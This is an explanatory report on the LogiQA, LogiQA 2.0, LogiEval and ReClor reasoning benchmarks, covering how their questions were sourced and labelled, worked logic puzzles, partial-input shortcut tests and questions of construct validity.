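# Benchmarks that test multi-step reasoning: LogiQA, ReClor and Humanity's Last Exam

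## What makes a question test reasoning rather than memory or reading?

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to compare models. These are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore answer questions in ordinary prose. Some benchmarks mainly test what a model remembers, and others test whether it can find information in a supplied passage. LogiQA reuses questions from China's civil service examination, ReClor draws on law and business school admission tests, and Humanity's Last Exam collects hard questions by subject experts. All three are meant to pose questions that a model has to work out in several steps, but whether they do is disputed.

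### Recalling, locating, deriving

"How many days does February have in a leap year?" tests memory, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't work it out by thinking harder.

The question "Did 1900 have a 29 February?" needs only reading if it comes with the passage "The calendar drops the leap day in century years unless 400 divides them, so 1900 had no 29 February," because the passage states the answer.

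Another kind of question might describe a woman born on 29 February 1896 who holds a birthday party only on the date itself, and ask how old she is at her first party. She is eight, because 1900 had no leap day and the next 29 February was in 1904. A reader who overlooks this may answer four. The correct answer is not in the passage and hardly anyone has it memorized, so the reader has to work it out from her rule for parties and the dates of leap years.

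That last question still requires the leap-year rule, from memory or from the passage, and most real questions mix reasoning with recall or reading in this way. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats retrieval and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, and places a question by how much the solver must transform the information to reach the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) puts "comprehension" between memorization and reasoning, using the word to mean association more than reading. In its example, Sammy wanted to go to where the people were, and the solver must choose where he might go. "Populated areas" beats "the desert" simply because "people" and "populated" go together. Multiple-choice tests contain many questions that can be answered by this kind of association.

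### Multi-step search

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search. The solver starts from the question *x*, moves through intermediate states, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, and stops at the first state that passes a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) for being a solution. Along the way, it tries intermediate steps, checks them and drops those that fail. Following a recipe also takes several steps, but in a search the next step and the stopping point depend on what the solver has found so far.

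A small puzzle shows how a question can test reasoning. A key lies in one of three boxes, and exactly one of their labels is true. The red label reads "The key is here", the blue label "The key is not here", and the green label "The key is not in the red box". If the key is in the red box, the red and blue labels are both true, so the red box is ruled out. If the key is in the blue box, only the green label is true, so the blue box is the answer.

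A solver who happened to start with blue would have finished in one try. A sharper one would notice that the red and green labels contradict each other, so one of them must be true. The blue label is therefore false and the key is in the blue box, which is the answer all three solvers write down.

Nwadike and colleagues argue that language models have particular difficulty with search. A model sends its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, so it cannot spend more layers on a harder question in a single pass. Writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, gets round this limit because the model can take its own text as new input and continue for as long as the question requires. In an idealised setting, a model that may write *t* steps can imitate any computation of *t* steps.

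Nwadike and colleagues use the phrase "multi-step conceptual search" for what is needed to answer questions in LogiQA, ReClor and the science and mathematics parts of Humanity's Last Exam. The phrase is a useful description of a kind of question, but it is not a settled technical term. In *Concept Layers* (2025), the "Conceptual Search Algorithm" is an unrelated procedure that enlarges a set of concepts by moving through a map of related ones. The description also doesn't fit whole benchmarks, since Nwadike and colleagues classify one ReClor question as comprehension and an art history question from Humanity's Last Exam as memorization.

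### The question and the solver

Someone who saw the box puzzle last week may just remember the answer, "blue". The same question can therefore test reasoning in one person and memory in another, however it is designed. For language models the worry is contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions or answers in training or through web search during the test. Practice on similar problems is a subtler concern. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next by habit.

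Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the difference between recalling and deriving an answer inside three fairly small models. They trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from each model's internal state just before it answered. For Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model, the classifier beat a constant guess by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of short science questions, but by only 18 on LogiQA. For the other two models, it barely beat the constant guess on LogiQA. This fits the idea that an answer is ready in advance when a model recalls it but not when it has to derive it. The evidence is rather uneven, though, because the classifier's margin for Qwen was just 22 points on a second recall benchmark, which covers biomedicine. Wang and colleagues also claim only an association, not a cause.

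Questions meant to test memory can also involve reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved four models' results on pure recall questions. The gains were small (1.1% and 1.3% on two question sets for GPT-OSS-20B), but they suggest that intermediate steps can help models somewhat with recall. As a partial remedy, *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, scores recall and reasoning questions separately to distinguish "don't know" from "can't reason".

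### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Much of what LogiQA and ReClor test is reasoning about conditional statements. In "if P then Q", P is *sufficient* for Q, meaning that P guarantees Q. Q is *necessary* for P, meaning that P cannot hold without Q.

Divisibility by 400 is sufficient for a year to be a leap year, but not necessary, since 2024 was a leap year too. Divisibility by 4 is necessary but not sufficient, since 1900 is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. In English, "only if" introduces a necessary condition, as in "a year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 4."

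People make two common errors with a statement such as "if 400 divides a year, it is a leap year." One is to reverse it and conclude that 400 must divide 2024 because 2024 was a leap year. The other is to negate both halves and conclude that 2024 was not a leap year because 400 does not divide it. Both errors treat a sufficient condition as necessary. It is valid to reverse the halves and negate them together, so if a year is not a leap year, 400 does not divide it.

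Exam writers often build distractors (wrong options that look right) from these errors. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a question from the dataset in which Hank promises to go climbing if it doesn't rain. It drizzles, and Jimmy concludes that Hank will not climb. When Hank climbs anyway, Jimmy accuses him of breaking his word, although Hank never said what he would do if it rained.

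All of this is deduction, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists three other kinds of reasoning: induction (inferring a general rule from cases), abduction (inferring the most plausible explanation) and analogy. In these, true premises don't guarantee a true conclusion.

### Why the older reading tests looked shallow

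Before 2020, the leading reading benchmarks included SQuAD, which has more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, each answered by a stretch of the passage, and MCTest, which has multiple-choice questions on children's stories. *An Analysis of Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara and Aizawa, 2016) found that logical reasoning was necessary for 1.2% of the questions in SQuAD and none of those in MCTest. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) cited this finding in arguing for a harder benchmark.

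Sugawara and Aizawa labelled 80 SQuAD questions and 120 MCTest questions by hand, so the 1.2% figure for SQuAD is a single question. "Logical reasoning" was one of ten labels, and arithmetic and cause and effect had their own. They marked 86.2% of the SQuAD sample as needing common sense, though mostly for recognising a paraphrase. So explicit logic was rare in these tests, but the questions could still take some thought.

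Yu and colleagues also cite a study of RACE, a benchmark of English exams for Chinese school pupils, in which crowd workers classified about 70% of 500 sampled questions as word matching, paraphrase or reasoning within a single sentence. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) collected questions on passages from seven kinds of source and found that neither length nor readability significantly affected difficulty, so longer or denser passages would probably not have made the RACE questions harder.

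### Hiding part of the question

A partial-input test checks whether a question needs all its parts by removing one and measuring how much the score falls. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the classic procedure, in which researchers cut every training and test example down to the part they want to keep, train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test it. With current models, researchers often skip the training and leave the question out of the prompt. If the score stays high, the benchmark probably contains a shortcut, meaning a feature, such as the wording of the options, that gives away the answer without the intended reasoning.

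Two raw scores are awkward to compare, because some of each is luck. The chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, is 25% with four options. A simple measure takes it out of both:

(partial score − chance) / (full score − chance)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model scores 85% on a four-option test and 40% when it sees only the options. The measure is (40 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.25, so the model keeps a quarter of its above-chance score without the passage or the question. Subtracting chance corrects for blind guessing. If a model solves a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance. Solving for *k* gives 0.8 for the full test and 0.2 for the options alone, and the measure is the second value divided by the first. This ratio is the report's own calculation, not an established statistic, and it becomes unstable when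 the full score is close to chance.

Benchmarks vary widely in how well models can answer without the full text. In SNLI, a model decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Feng and colleagues' model scored 88.28% on the pairs and 70.10% with the first sentence hidden. Since chance is one third, it kept 0.67 of its above-chance accuracy. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, found a more extreme case in the Children's Book Test, where the model supplies a word missing from a story. One model chose missing verbs slightly better without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). On SQuAD, by contrast, a model gave exactly the right answer 70.7% of the time with both the question and the passage, but only 0.6% with the question alone and 10.9% with the passage alone. Even so, a question can require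 the whole text without requiring logic. Sugawara and Aizawa found one logical question in 80 in SQuAD.

A low score from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't prove that shortcuts are absent, either. Feng and colleagues planted a code word in each sentence of SNLI's sentence pairs, so that the two words gave away the answer only in combination. No partial-input test could detect them, but a model that saw both sentences could score perfectly. The problem also occurs naturally, in a less extreme form. When they gave their second-sentence model the last noun of the hidden sentence, it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong.

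A high score from the answer options alone does not prove that a model cheats. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 34% accuracy without the question, against 10% by chance, but adds that a model need not rely on cues in the options when it also has the question. Using those cues may also take reasoning. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow shortcut. Or it might reason that the other three do not degrade, infer that the missing question was about recycling, and answer that question.

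In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 recent models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science benchmark. The researchers sorted 180 of the models' written explanations by strategy. If a model tried to guess the missing question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time when its answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions before, and a written explanation is only weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Still, options-only success seems to be more a reason to inspect the questions than proof that they are flawed.

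### Construct validity

A benchmark that passes every partial-input test may still not measure reasoning. Psychologists, who have long measured things like personality that nobody can observe directly, use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that users care less about a system's score on a particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics.

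*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark makers ensure that their tests measure what they claim to. The study selected 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark from 46,114 papers at leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed them. Reasoning was the stated subject of 18.5% of these papers. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

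The review ends with eight recommendations: define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative questions, admit the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the claim to validity. Bean and colleagues apply them to GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. They conclude that it is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that problems arise when people treat its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

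One standard way to justify treating a score as a measure of reasoning is to show that it agrees with other tests of reasoning (convergent validity) and agrees less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models. When Kearns applied psychologists' usual statistical model to the scores of many language models on a varied set of tasks, he found one dominant factor that looked like a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so two reasoning benchmarks whose scores rise together may be measuring nothing more specific than size.

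## How are LogiQA's questions made, and what does solving one involve?

Liu and colleagues took LogiQA's questions from China's National Civil Servants Examination, which tests applicants for government jobs on critical thinking and problem solving. Exam questions suit benchmark builders because specialists write them, thousands are freely available and each has an official answer. A common alternative is to have a program generate puzzles from logical rules, but Liu and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey of the field that such puzzles tend to repeat the same patterns.

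### From exam paper to dataset

The 2020 team collected 13,918 questions, with their answers, from the exam's official website. They first removed every question that did not have exactly four options. They then removed questions with images or tables, and those containing the words "underlined" or "sort sentences", because underlining and sentence numbers are hard to reproduce in plain text. They also left out questions that relied heavily on mathematics. After they removed duplicates, 8,678 questions (62%) remained.

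Most of these filters concern format, and the team relied largely on the exam itself to supply questions that require logic, which not all of them do. One question defines children's products as anything meant for play or use by children aged 12 or under, and the solver must pick an example. The official answer is comic books for children of about 10. Liu and colleagues explain that the key is the age limit, but milk powder for babies, another option, also meets it. Presumably milk powder is wrong because babies eat it, but ruling it out on that basis depends more on how the solver interprets "use" than on deduction.

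Five professional English speakers translated the questions from Chinese, and three proofreaders sent back any translation they rejected. Accuracy matters more here than in most translation because an answer can depend on a phrase like "only if". The team also released the Chinese originals.

A LogiQA passage averages about 77 words, its question 12 and each answer option 16. Liu and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the questions, 867 of them, as a test set, but later researchers have used a different split. *Modeling Hierarchical Reasoning Chains by Linking Discourse Units and Key Phrases* (2023) reports 7,376 questions for training, 651 for development and 651 for testing. Two papers that give a LogiQA score may therefore have tested their models on different questions.

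### Five kinds of deduction

Liu and colleagues sorted the test questions by hand into five kinds of deduction, which they took from a logic textbook by Patrick Hurley. The percentages are shares of the test set.

- *Categorical* reasoning (30.8%) is about whether something belongs to a group, and typically involves words such as "all", "no" and "some". One LogiQA question fits the description well. No resident of dormitory A is a textile worker, and the passage concludes that some people in workshop B don't live in dormitory A. The solver must find the missing premise, which is that some textile workers work in workshop B.
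- *Sufficient conditional* reasoning (27.6%) uses statements of the form "if P then Q", such as Hank's promise to go climbing if it doesn't rain.
- *Necessary conditional* reasoning (24.7%) uses "P only if Q". In one example, a nation's education can reach a new stage only if the government strengthens basic education, and a nation needs strong education to stand out. The official conclusion is that standing out requires stronger basic education. This follows only if "strong" education and education at "a new stage" are the same thing, as the reader has to assume.
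- *Disjunctive* reasoning (18.5%) starts from an "either ... or" statement. Mark went to the gym or visited his teacher last night. He would have visited only with an appointment, and he had none, so he went to the gym. If he had driven, he wouldn't have gone to the gym, so he didn't drive.
- *Conjunctive* reasoning (21.3%) involves "both ... and" statements, where a conclusion holds only if all of its premises do.

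The shares add up to 122.9% because a question can belong to several kinds. The example about Mark's evening, which Liu and colleagues use to illustrate disjunction, also takes two conditional steps. The two conditional kinds differ mostly in wording, since "If P then Q" and "P only if Q" both rule out the same situation, P without Q. But a reader may find one form much easier to misread than the other.

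### Working through the football question

The paper's example of conjunctive reasoning is about a football coach with six players, U, V, W, X, Y and Z. The coach has four rules:

1. Exactly one of V and X is on the field.
2. V is off only if U is off.
3. If W is on, X is on.
4. If Y and Z are both on, W is on.

U and Z are both on the field, and the solver must choose the arrangement that fits. The reasoning goes like this:

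1. V can be off only when U is off. U is on, so V is on.
2. V and X never play together, so X is off.
3. W never plays without X, so W is off.
4. Y and Z together would require W, so they are not both on.
5. Z is on, so Y is off.

The correct option is therefore that V is on and Y is off.

No single step is hard, but the first, third and fourth require the solver to swap the two halves of a conditional and negate both. Reading the rules only forwards, the solver can't work out what follows from U being on. The solver also has to choose the right starting point. Z appears only in the fourth rule, together with Y, so a solver who begins with Z gets stuck and has to go back to U. This is a small amount of multi-step search, though once the solver has found the right start, each step forces the next.

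The distractors are well made because each is right about one player and wrong about the other. One puts X on and Y off, another puts V and W both on, and the third puts V and Y both off. A solver who knew only that Y was off could not rule out any of the four options.

But the answer options also shorten the reasoning from five steps to three. The first step eliminates the option with V off, the second the option with X on, and the third the option with W on. Only the correct option is left, so the solver never has to work out where Y is.

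Liu and colleagues count another question among the hardest in the dataset. A company must choose four people from three women (A, B and C) and five men (D, E, F, X and Y). The group must include both sexes. D can't go with A, B can't go with C, and F can't go with Y. The solver must work out what follows if the company chooses D. Liu and colleagues expect a solver to list the possible groups and compare them with the options, but there is a quicker way. Choosing D excludes A, the group needs a woman, and B and C can't both go, so the answer is that the group must include exactly one of B and C.

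The other three options are that choosing F means choosing Y, that choosing E means choosing X, and that the company must choose X or Y. The permitted group B, D, E and F disproves all three. Finding such a counterexample is a different skill from following a chain of rules, and a solver who finds it doesn't need the chain.

### How a conditional becomes a distractor

The salmon question shows how an exam writer can turn a true statement into a wrong option. According to the passage, salmon can't swim in Flower Bay if there is a dam downstream, and they swim there only if the trees on the shore have lost their leaves. If many sea eagles and brown bears gather in the bay, the salmon are migrating. Many salmon are swimming there now, and the solver must decide what follows.

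The leaves are gone, because there are salmon only when the trees are bare. One of the wrong options is that there are many sea eagles and brown bears in the bay. The passage allows a reader to infer salmon from bears, but choosing this option means inferring bears from salmon. A question writer can make this kind of wrong option from any conditional "if P then Q" by having the passage establish Q and offering P as an option.

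Another distractor is that eagles and bears eat salmon. This is true in nature but doesn't follow from the passage, so it can mislead a solver who answers from general knowledge. The passage rules out the remaining option, a dam downstream, because with a dam there would be no salmon. RoBERTa, the strongest model in the 2020 paper, chose the dam. Liu and colleagues think it overlooked the "not" in the rule about dams.

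### What models could do in 2020

Liu and colleagues first tested methods that involve no understanding. Word matching, which picks the option that shares the most words with the passage and question, scored 28.37%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. A related method that compares short runs of words scored 22.51%. Three neural networks from earlier work on reading tests scored between 28.76% and 31.10%.

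BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, did slightly better, with 32.08% and 35.31%. Liu and colleagues first trained both models on LogiQA's training questions. Unlike today's chatbots, each model read the passage, the question and one option as a single text, gave it a score, and repeated this for the other options. The option with the highest score became its answer. Neither model wrote out intermediate steps, so any reasoning had to happen in a single pass.

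Three postgraduate students averaged 86% on 500 of the test questions. The paper also gives a human "ceiling" of 95%, which counts a question as solved if any of the three got it right. Three people guessing blindly would reach about 58% on that measure, so the students' average is the fairer comparison. On the Chinese originals, the students averaged 88% and a Chinese version of RoBERTa scored 37.33%, so poor translation probably does not explain the models' low scores.

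Long questions were not harder either. RoBERTa scored 31.31% on questions of up to 100 words and 40.38% on those above 200, although only 61 questions were that long. Training it on other benchmarks didn't help. After training on RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese school pupils, it scored 26.86% on LogiQA. Further training on LogiQA raised this to 35.07%, about what it would have scored without RACE. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that LogiQA poses a different kind of challenge. They may be right, but RoBERTa scored only ten points above chance, so its results are weak evidence of a difference in kind.

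The paper also breaks down RoBERTa's accuracy by kind of deduction. The last column below multiplies each kind's share by its accuracy.

| Kind of deduction | Share of test questions | RoBERTa's accuracy | Share × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | 30.8% | 55.00% | 16.9% |
| Sufficient conditional | 27.6% | 17.11% | 4.7% |
| Necessary conditional | 24.7% | 19.29% | 4.8% |
| Disjunctive | 18.5% | 22.67% | 4.2% |
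| Conjunctive | 21.3% | 21.98% | 4.7% |

The numbers look odd, which casts doubt on the obvious reading that RoBERTa could handle groups and categories but not conditionals. Four of the five accuracies are below chance, and the last column adds up to 35.3%, RoBERTa's score on the whole test. The column should add up to more, because a right answer to a question with two labels counts twice. The totals can match only if RoBERTa got every question with more than one label wrong. There may have been as many as 200 of these, and random guessing would have got about a quarter of them right.

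More likely, the breakdown counts each right answer under only one kind of reasoning. Some of the accuracies would then be too low, and the gap between categorical reasoning and the rest may be smaller than it looks.

### Hiding the passage

To check for shortcuts, Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa with part of the input hidden. Its accuracy fell from 35.31% to 28.92% without the passage. It fell less without the question, probably because LogiQA's questions are much alike ("Which can be inferred?"). The team concluded that the dataset's bias is weak. For comparison, they cited Cosmos QA, a benchmark of common-sense questions about blog posts, where accuracy fell from 67.1% to 55.9% without the passage. They attribute those figures to RoBERTa, but *Cosmos QA* (2019) reports them for BERT.

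The two falls are similar as proportions of the raw scores, at 18% and 17%. But after subtracting chance (25% on both benchmarks), RoBERTa kept (28.92 − 25) / (35.31 − 25) = 0.38 of its above-chance accuracy on LogiQA, while BERT kept (55.9 − 25) / (67.1 − 25) = 0.73 on Cosmos QA. By this measure, LogiQA depends on its passages much more than Cosmos QA does, a strength that the LogiQA paper understates.

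The 0.38 figure is very uncertain, however, because a score of 28.92% on 867 questions has a margin of error of about three points either way. Even if the full score were exact, RoBERTa might have kept anywhere from a tenth to two thirds of its advantage.

A bigger problem is that RoBERTa scored only ten points above chance with the full input, so hiding the passage could lower its score by ten points at most. The test would miss any shortcut that RoBERTa was too weak to find. Feng and colleagues describe this happening with SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark whose makers chose wrong options that fooled a group of simple models, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, then solved it easily.

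The remaining 38% also doesn't prove that RoBERTa ignored the passage when it had one. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the context in sentence-pair tests so that a model that couldn't see it would fail. Models that saw the context got most of these cases right, even though they could have scored well on the original tests without it. So the 2020 test doesn't settle whether LogiQA is biased. A more informative version would use a model that solves most of the questions.

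### LogiQA 2.0

Hanmeng Liu, who had worked on the original, led a second version, *LogiQA2.0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It added practice questions from other sources and newly released exam questions, which are plentiful because about 20 Chinese provinces hold the exam every year. According to the 2025 survey, the enlarged dataset has 15,937 questions.

They also had a data company, Speechocean, translate the dataset again. Translators had to keep the original logic and make each pronoun refer to only one thing. A sample question from the Chinese version shows why the pronoun rule matters. According to its passage, most graduates of the Ivy League, a group of eight American universities, join the social elite, and "most of them" earn over $200,000 a year. Solvers must decide whether it follows that some members of the elite earn that much.

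If "them" means the elite, the correct answer follows directly. If it means the graduates, the answer takes one more step, because two majorities of the same group must overlap, so some graduates are both in the elite and highly paid. Both readings lead to the same answer here, but they might not on another question. One wrong option is that some political leaders belong to the elite. Most people would accept that, but it doesn't follow from the passage, which states only that many political leaders went to these universities. Those leaders could all be among the minority of graduates who never joined the elite.

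Speechocean's work took 667 hours and cost 45,000 yuan. The time comes to about two and a half minutes for each of the 15,937 questions, which is hardly enough to translate some 150 words from scratch, so much of the work was probably revision. Three workers then answered every question. If at least two of them disagreed with the official answer, Speechocean translated the question again. This is a sensible check on the translation, but it assumes the official answer is correct.

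Five workers labelled the questions by kind of deduction, each looking for one kind. The labels can fit awkwardly, as in one of the repository's samples. In its passage, medieval Arab scholars translated Greek manuscripts when they needed them. The argument is that Arab poets can't have been interested in Aristotle's theory of poetry, because an interested poet would have wanted to read Homer, who wasn't translated into Arabic until modern times. The solver must choose the option that best supports this argument.

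The answer is that some Arab translators had Homer's poems in Greek. This supports the argument by ruling out a lack of manuscripts as the reason the poems weren't translated. The workers labelled the question as sufficient conditional, necessary conditional and conjunctive reasoning, and it does contain conditionals. But an answer can support an argument more or less strongly, while in a deduction the conclusion either follows or doesn't. The five labels don't distinguish between the two, so LogiQA's questions are probably less purely deductive than the labels suggest.

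The second version also has a new format, in which the solver reads some premises and a conclusion and decides whether the conclusion follows. In one example, a software company's employees include three Cantonese, one person from Beijing and three northerners. Four people only develop software and two only sell it. The conclusion is that there are at least 7 people and at most 12, and the official label is "not entailed". Six people would be enough, because Beijing is in the north and the Beijinger may be one of the three northerners. Solving this question therefore takes some knowledge of geography as well as logic.

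Researchers still use both versions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used the original LogiQA as one of two "widely used" reasoning datasets in its experiments on written reasoning. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) tested models on 500 multiple-choice questions and 500 premise-and-conclusion questions from LogiQA 2.0.

### LogiEval

Some of the same researchers later introduced LogiEval in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,235 questions come from the Chinese civil service exam, American law and business school admission tests, Indian entrance tests for banks and business schools, and several IQ and aptitude tests. This time they kept each question in its original language, Chinese or English, to avoid the biases that translation can introduce.

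LogiQA's labels cover only deduction, whereas LogiEval has 3,681 deductive, 1,214 inductive, 961 abductive and 379 analogical questions. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, suggested a label for each LogiEval question, and three people reviewed the suggestions and decided by majority vote. The reviewers agreed fairly well (0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect), though reviewers who start from a suggestion tend to agree with it.

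LogiEval also has ten question formats. Some are common in aptitude tests, such as finding the odd one out or working out how two people are related. In "definition matching", the solver applies a definition to cases, as in LogiQA's question on children's products. More than half of the questions (3,402) are textual entailment, where the solver decides whether a conclusion follows from a text, and the smallest format has only 55. Since most questions have three options, random guessing would score about 29% on LogiEval as a whole, compared with 25% on LogiQA.

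LogiQA also records how many human candidates answered a question correctly, which few home-made benchmarks can do. The LogiQA paper uses these figures to argue that different questions are hard for models than for people. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on groups of seven answers, which is far too few.

In mid-2025, seven reasoning models (models trained to write long steps before answering) scored between 78.74% and 81.41% overall. Their ranking is not very informative. DeepSeek R1 came first with 81.41%, but its results on the four kinds of inference, weighted by the number of questions, average 79.4%. Scores differed more between formats. On argument analysis, a four-option format close to LogiQA's, the models scored 81% to 90%, while people averaged 85.2%. On syllogisms (two premises and a conclusion about groups), the models scored only 52% to 73%. The paper calls the lowest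 of these scores nearly random for five-option questions, but random guessing would give 20%.

To keep the benchmark useful as models improved, Liu and colleagues also made a harder version through adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions that chosen models fail. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B three attempts at each question and kept the 1,617 that it mostly got wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model from early 2025, scored 37.97% on them. Liu and colleagues conclude that small and large models share "fundamental reasoning bottlenecks". They also write that Gemini failed 82.3% of the questions that the smaller Qwen model had failed, which can't be right if Gemini answered 38% of them correctly.

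Filtering by failure keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, because a model that reasons well will get those "wrong" too. On the textual entailment questions in the hard set, the Google model scored 28%. Most of these questions have three options, so it would have done better by guessing, and a model that merely found them difficult should not fall below chance. Some of the gap may come from misleading questions that fool both models, and the rest may come from questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer.

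## How does ReClor differ, and how many of its answers can be guessed from the options?

ReClor's 6,138 logical reasoning questions come from two American admission tests, the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), which business schools use. Yu and colleagues collected the questions from websites and books, taking 91% from real exams and the rest from practice papers. Like LogiQA, ReClor uses exam questions because writing good ones takes training that most paid online workers don't have.

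The original questions have five options. To comply with US fair use rules, Yu and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one of the four wrong ones at random. This raised the score expected by guessing at random from 20% to 25%. It also made some questions easier, because the deleted option must have been the most tempting wrong one in about a quarter of all questions.

ReClor passages average 74 words, about the same as LogiQA passages. Passages in RACE, a benchmark of school English exams, average 322 words, and Yu and colleagues point out that many sentences in these passages are irrelevant to the question. But ReClor's answer options average about 21 words, against 5 in RACE, so a model that sees only the options has more text to guess from.

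### Judging an argument

LogiQA's five labels all describe deduction. Yu and colleagues sorted ReClor's 1,000 test questions by hand into 17 types, few of which involve strict deduction. The four most common types are finding the flaw in an argument (11.7%), finding an assumption it needs (11.4%), weakening it (11.3%) and strengthening it (9.4%). Only 4.6% of the questions are about what follows logically from a set of statements.

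One of these deductive questions, which could easily have come from LogiQA, is about monsters. Its premises are that all horrific monsters are threatening, that physically dangerous monsters are threatening, and that even a physically harmless monster is horrific if it inspires revulsion. The right answer is that a monster is threatening if it inspires revulsion and is psychologically but not physically dangerous. Revulsion makes it horrific, and horrific monsters are threatening, so the psychological danger is irrelevant. One wrong option is that any threatening monster is horrific, which reverses the first premise.

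Other questions ask the solver to find the option that casts the most doubt on an argument. In one, supporters of DNA fingerprinting, which was new when the question was written, claim astronomically high odds against a chance match between a suspect and a sample from a crime scene. Those odds assume that the characteristics in a DNA pattern are independent of each other. The correct answer is that people within certain subgroups share whole sets of characteristics.

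Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10 has each of two characteristics. If the two are independent, one person in 100 has both. If they always occur together, one person in 10 has both, and a chance match is ten times as likely. This doesn't prove the supporters wrong, because the true odds against a chance match might still be very high. The option is right because it weakens their claim more than the other three do, so the solver has to compare how much each option weakens it.

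### The question about the purpose of laws

Questions about flaws combine both skills. One of Yu and colleagues' worked examples has this argument: if laws are meant to make people happier, that gives us a basis for criticising the current ones and suggesting others. So if that is not their purpose, we have no basis for evaluating existing laws, and they are legitimate simply because they are the laws. The solver has to choose the option that describes the flaw:

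1. The first statement has the form "if happiness is the purpose, there is a basis for criticism".
2. The second has the form "if happiness is not the purpose, there is no basis for criticism".
3. The second is the first with both halves negated, which doesn't follow. Laws might have some other purpose, such as fairness, that also gives a basis for criticism.
4. The argument therefore treats happiness as necessary for criticism, when the first statement made it only sufficient.

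The right option describes this mistake in general terms, as treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one. The three distractors describe real errors that the argument doesn't make: drawing a conclusion about how things are from claims about how they should be, inferring a cause from a correlation, and using one word in two senses. The argument's final step, from having no basis for evaluation to being legitimate, is also doubtful, but none of the options describes it.

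So the solver must find the flaw and then recognise an abstract description of it. Yu and colleagues note that this takes some prior knowledge of logical rules. A person who had never heard of necessary and sufficient conditions might see the flaw and still not know which option to choose.

### Showing models only the options

Exam writers can unintentionally leave clues in their options, and Yu and colleagues looked for simple ones first. Right options were slightly longer than wrong ones, averaging 23.1 words or word pieces compared with 21.8. Some words also appeared in right options more often than expected. "Motive" occurred in 23 options, 65% of which were right. For the tenth word on their list of such words, 52% of the options containing it were right.

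Luck may explain many of these figures, even though only a quarter of all options are right. A word that occurs in 21 options has about a 0.6% chance of appearing in 11 or more right ones (52%) by luck. ReClor's training questions contain about 380,000 words of answer options, and probably hundreds of different words are about that common, so a few of them would reach 52% by chance.

Yu and colleagues then trained five language models to answer from the options alone, without the passage or the question. They used the early OpenAI models GPT and GPT-2, and the smaller ("base") versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, training each four times from different random starting points. The models' average scores on the test questions ranged from 41.7% to 43.2%. Blind guessing on 1,000 questions would nearly always score within three points of 25%, so the options contain some clues to the answers.

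A test question went into the EASY set if any one model got it right in all four of its runs. Each model contributed between 200 and 245 questions, many of them the same, which made 440 different questions in all. The other 560 form the HARD set.

The reason for running each model four times was to exclude lucky guesses. The chance of guessing one four-option question correctly four times in a row is

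0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0039, or 0.39%

That is about 4 questions in 1,000 for each model, and at most about 20 for all five combined. By this calculation, nearly all of the 440 EASY questions can be answered from the options alone.

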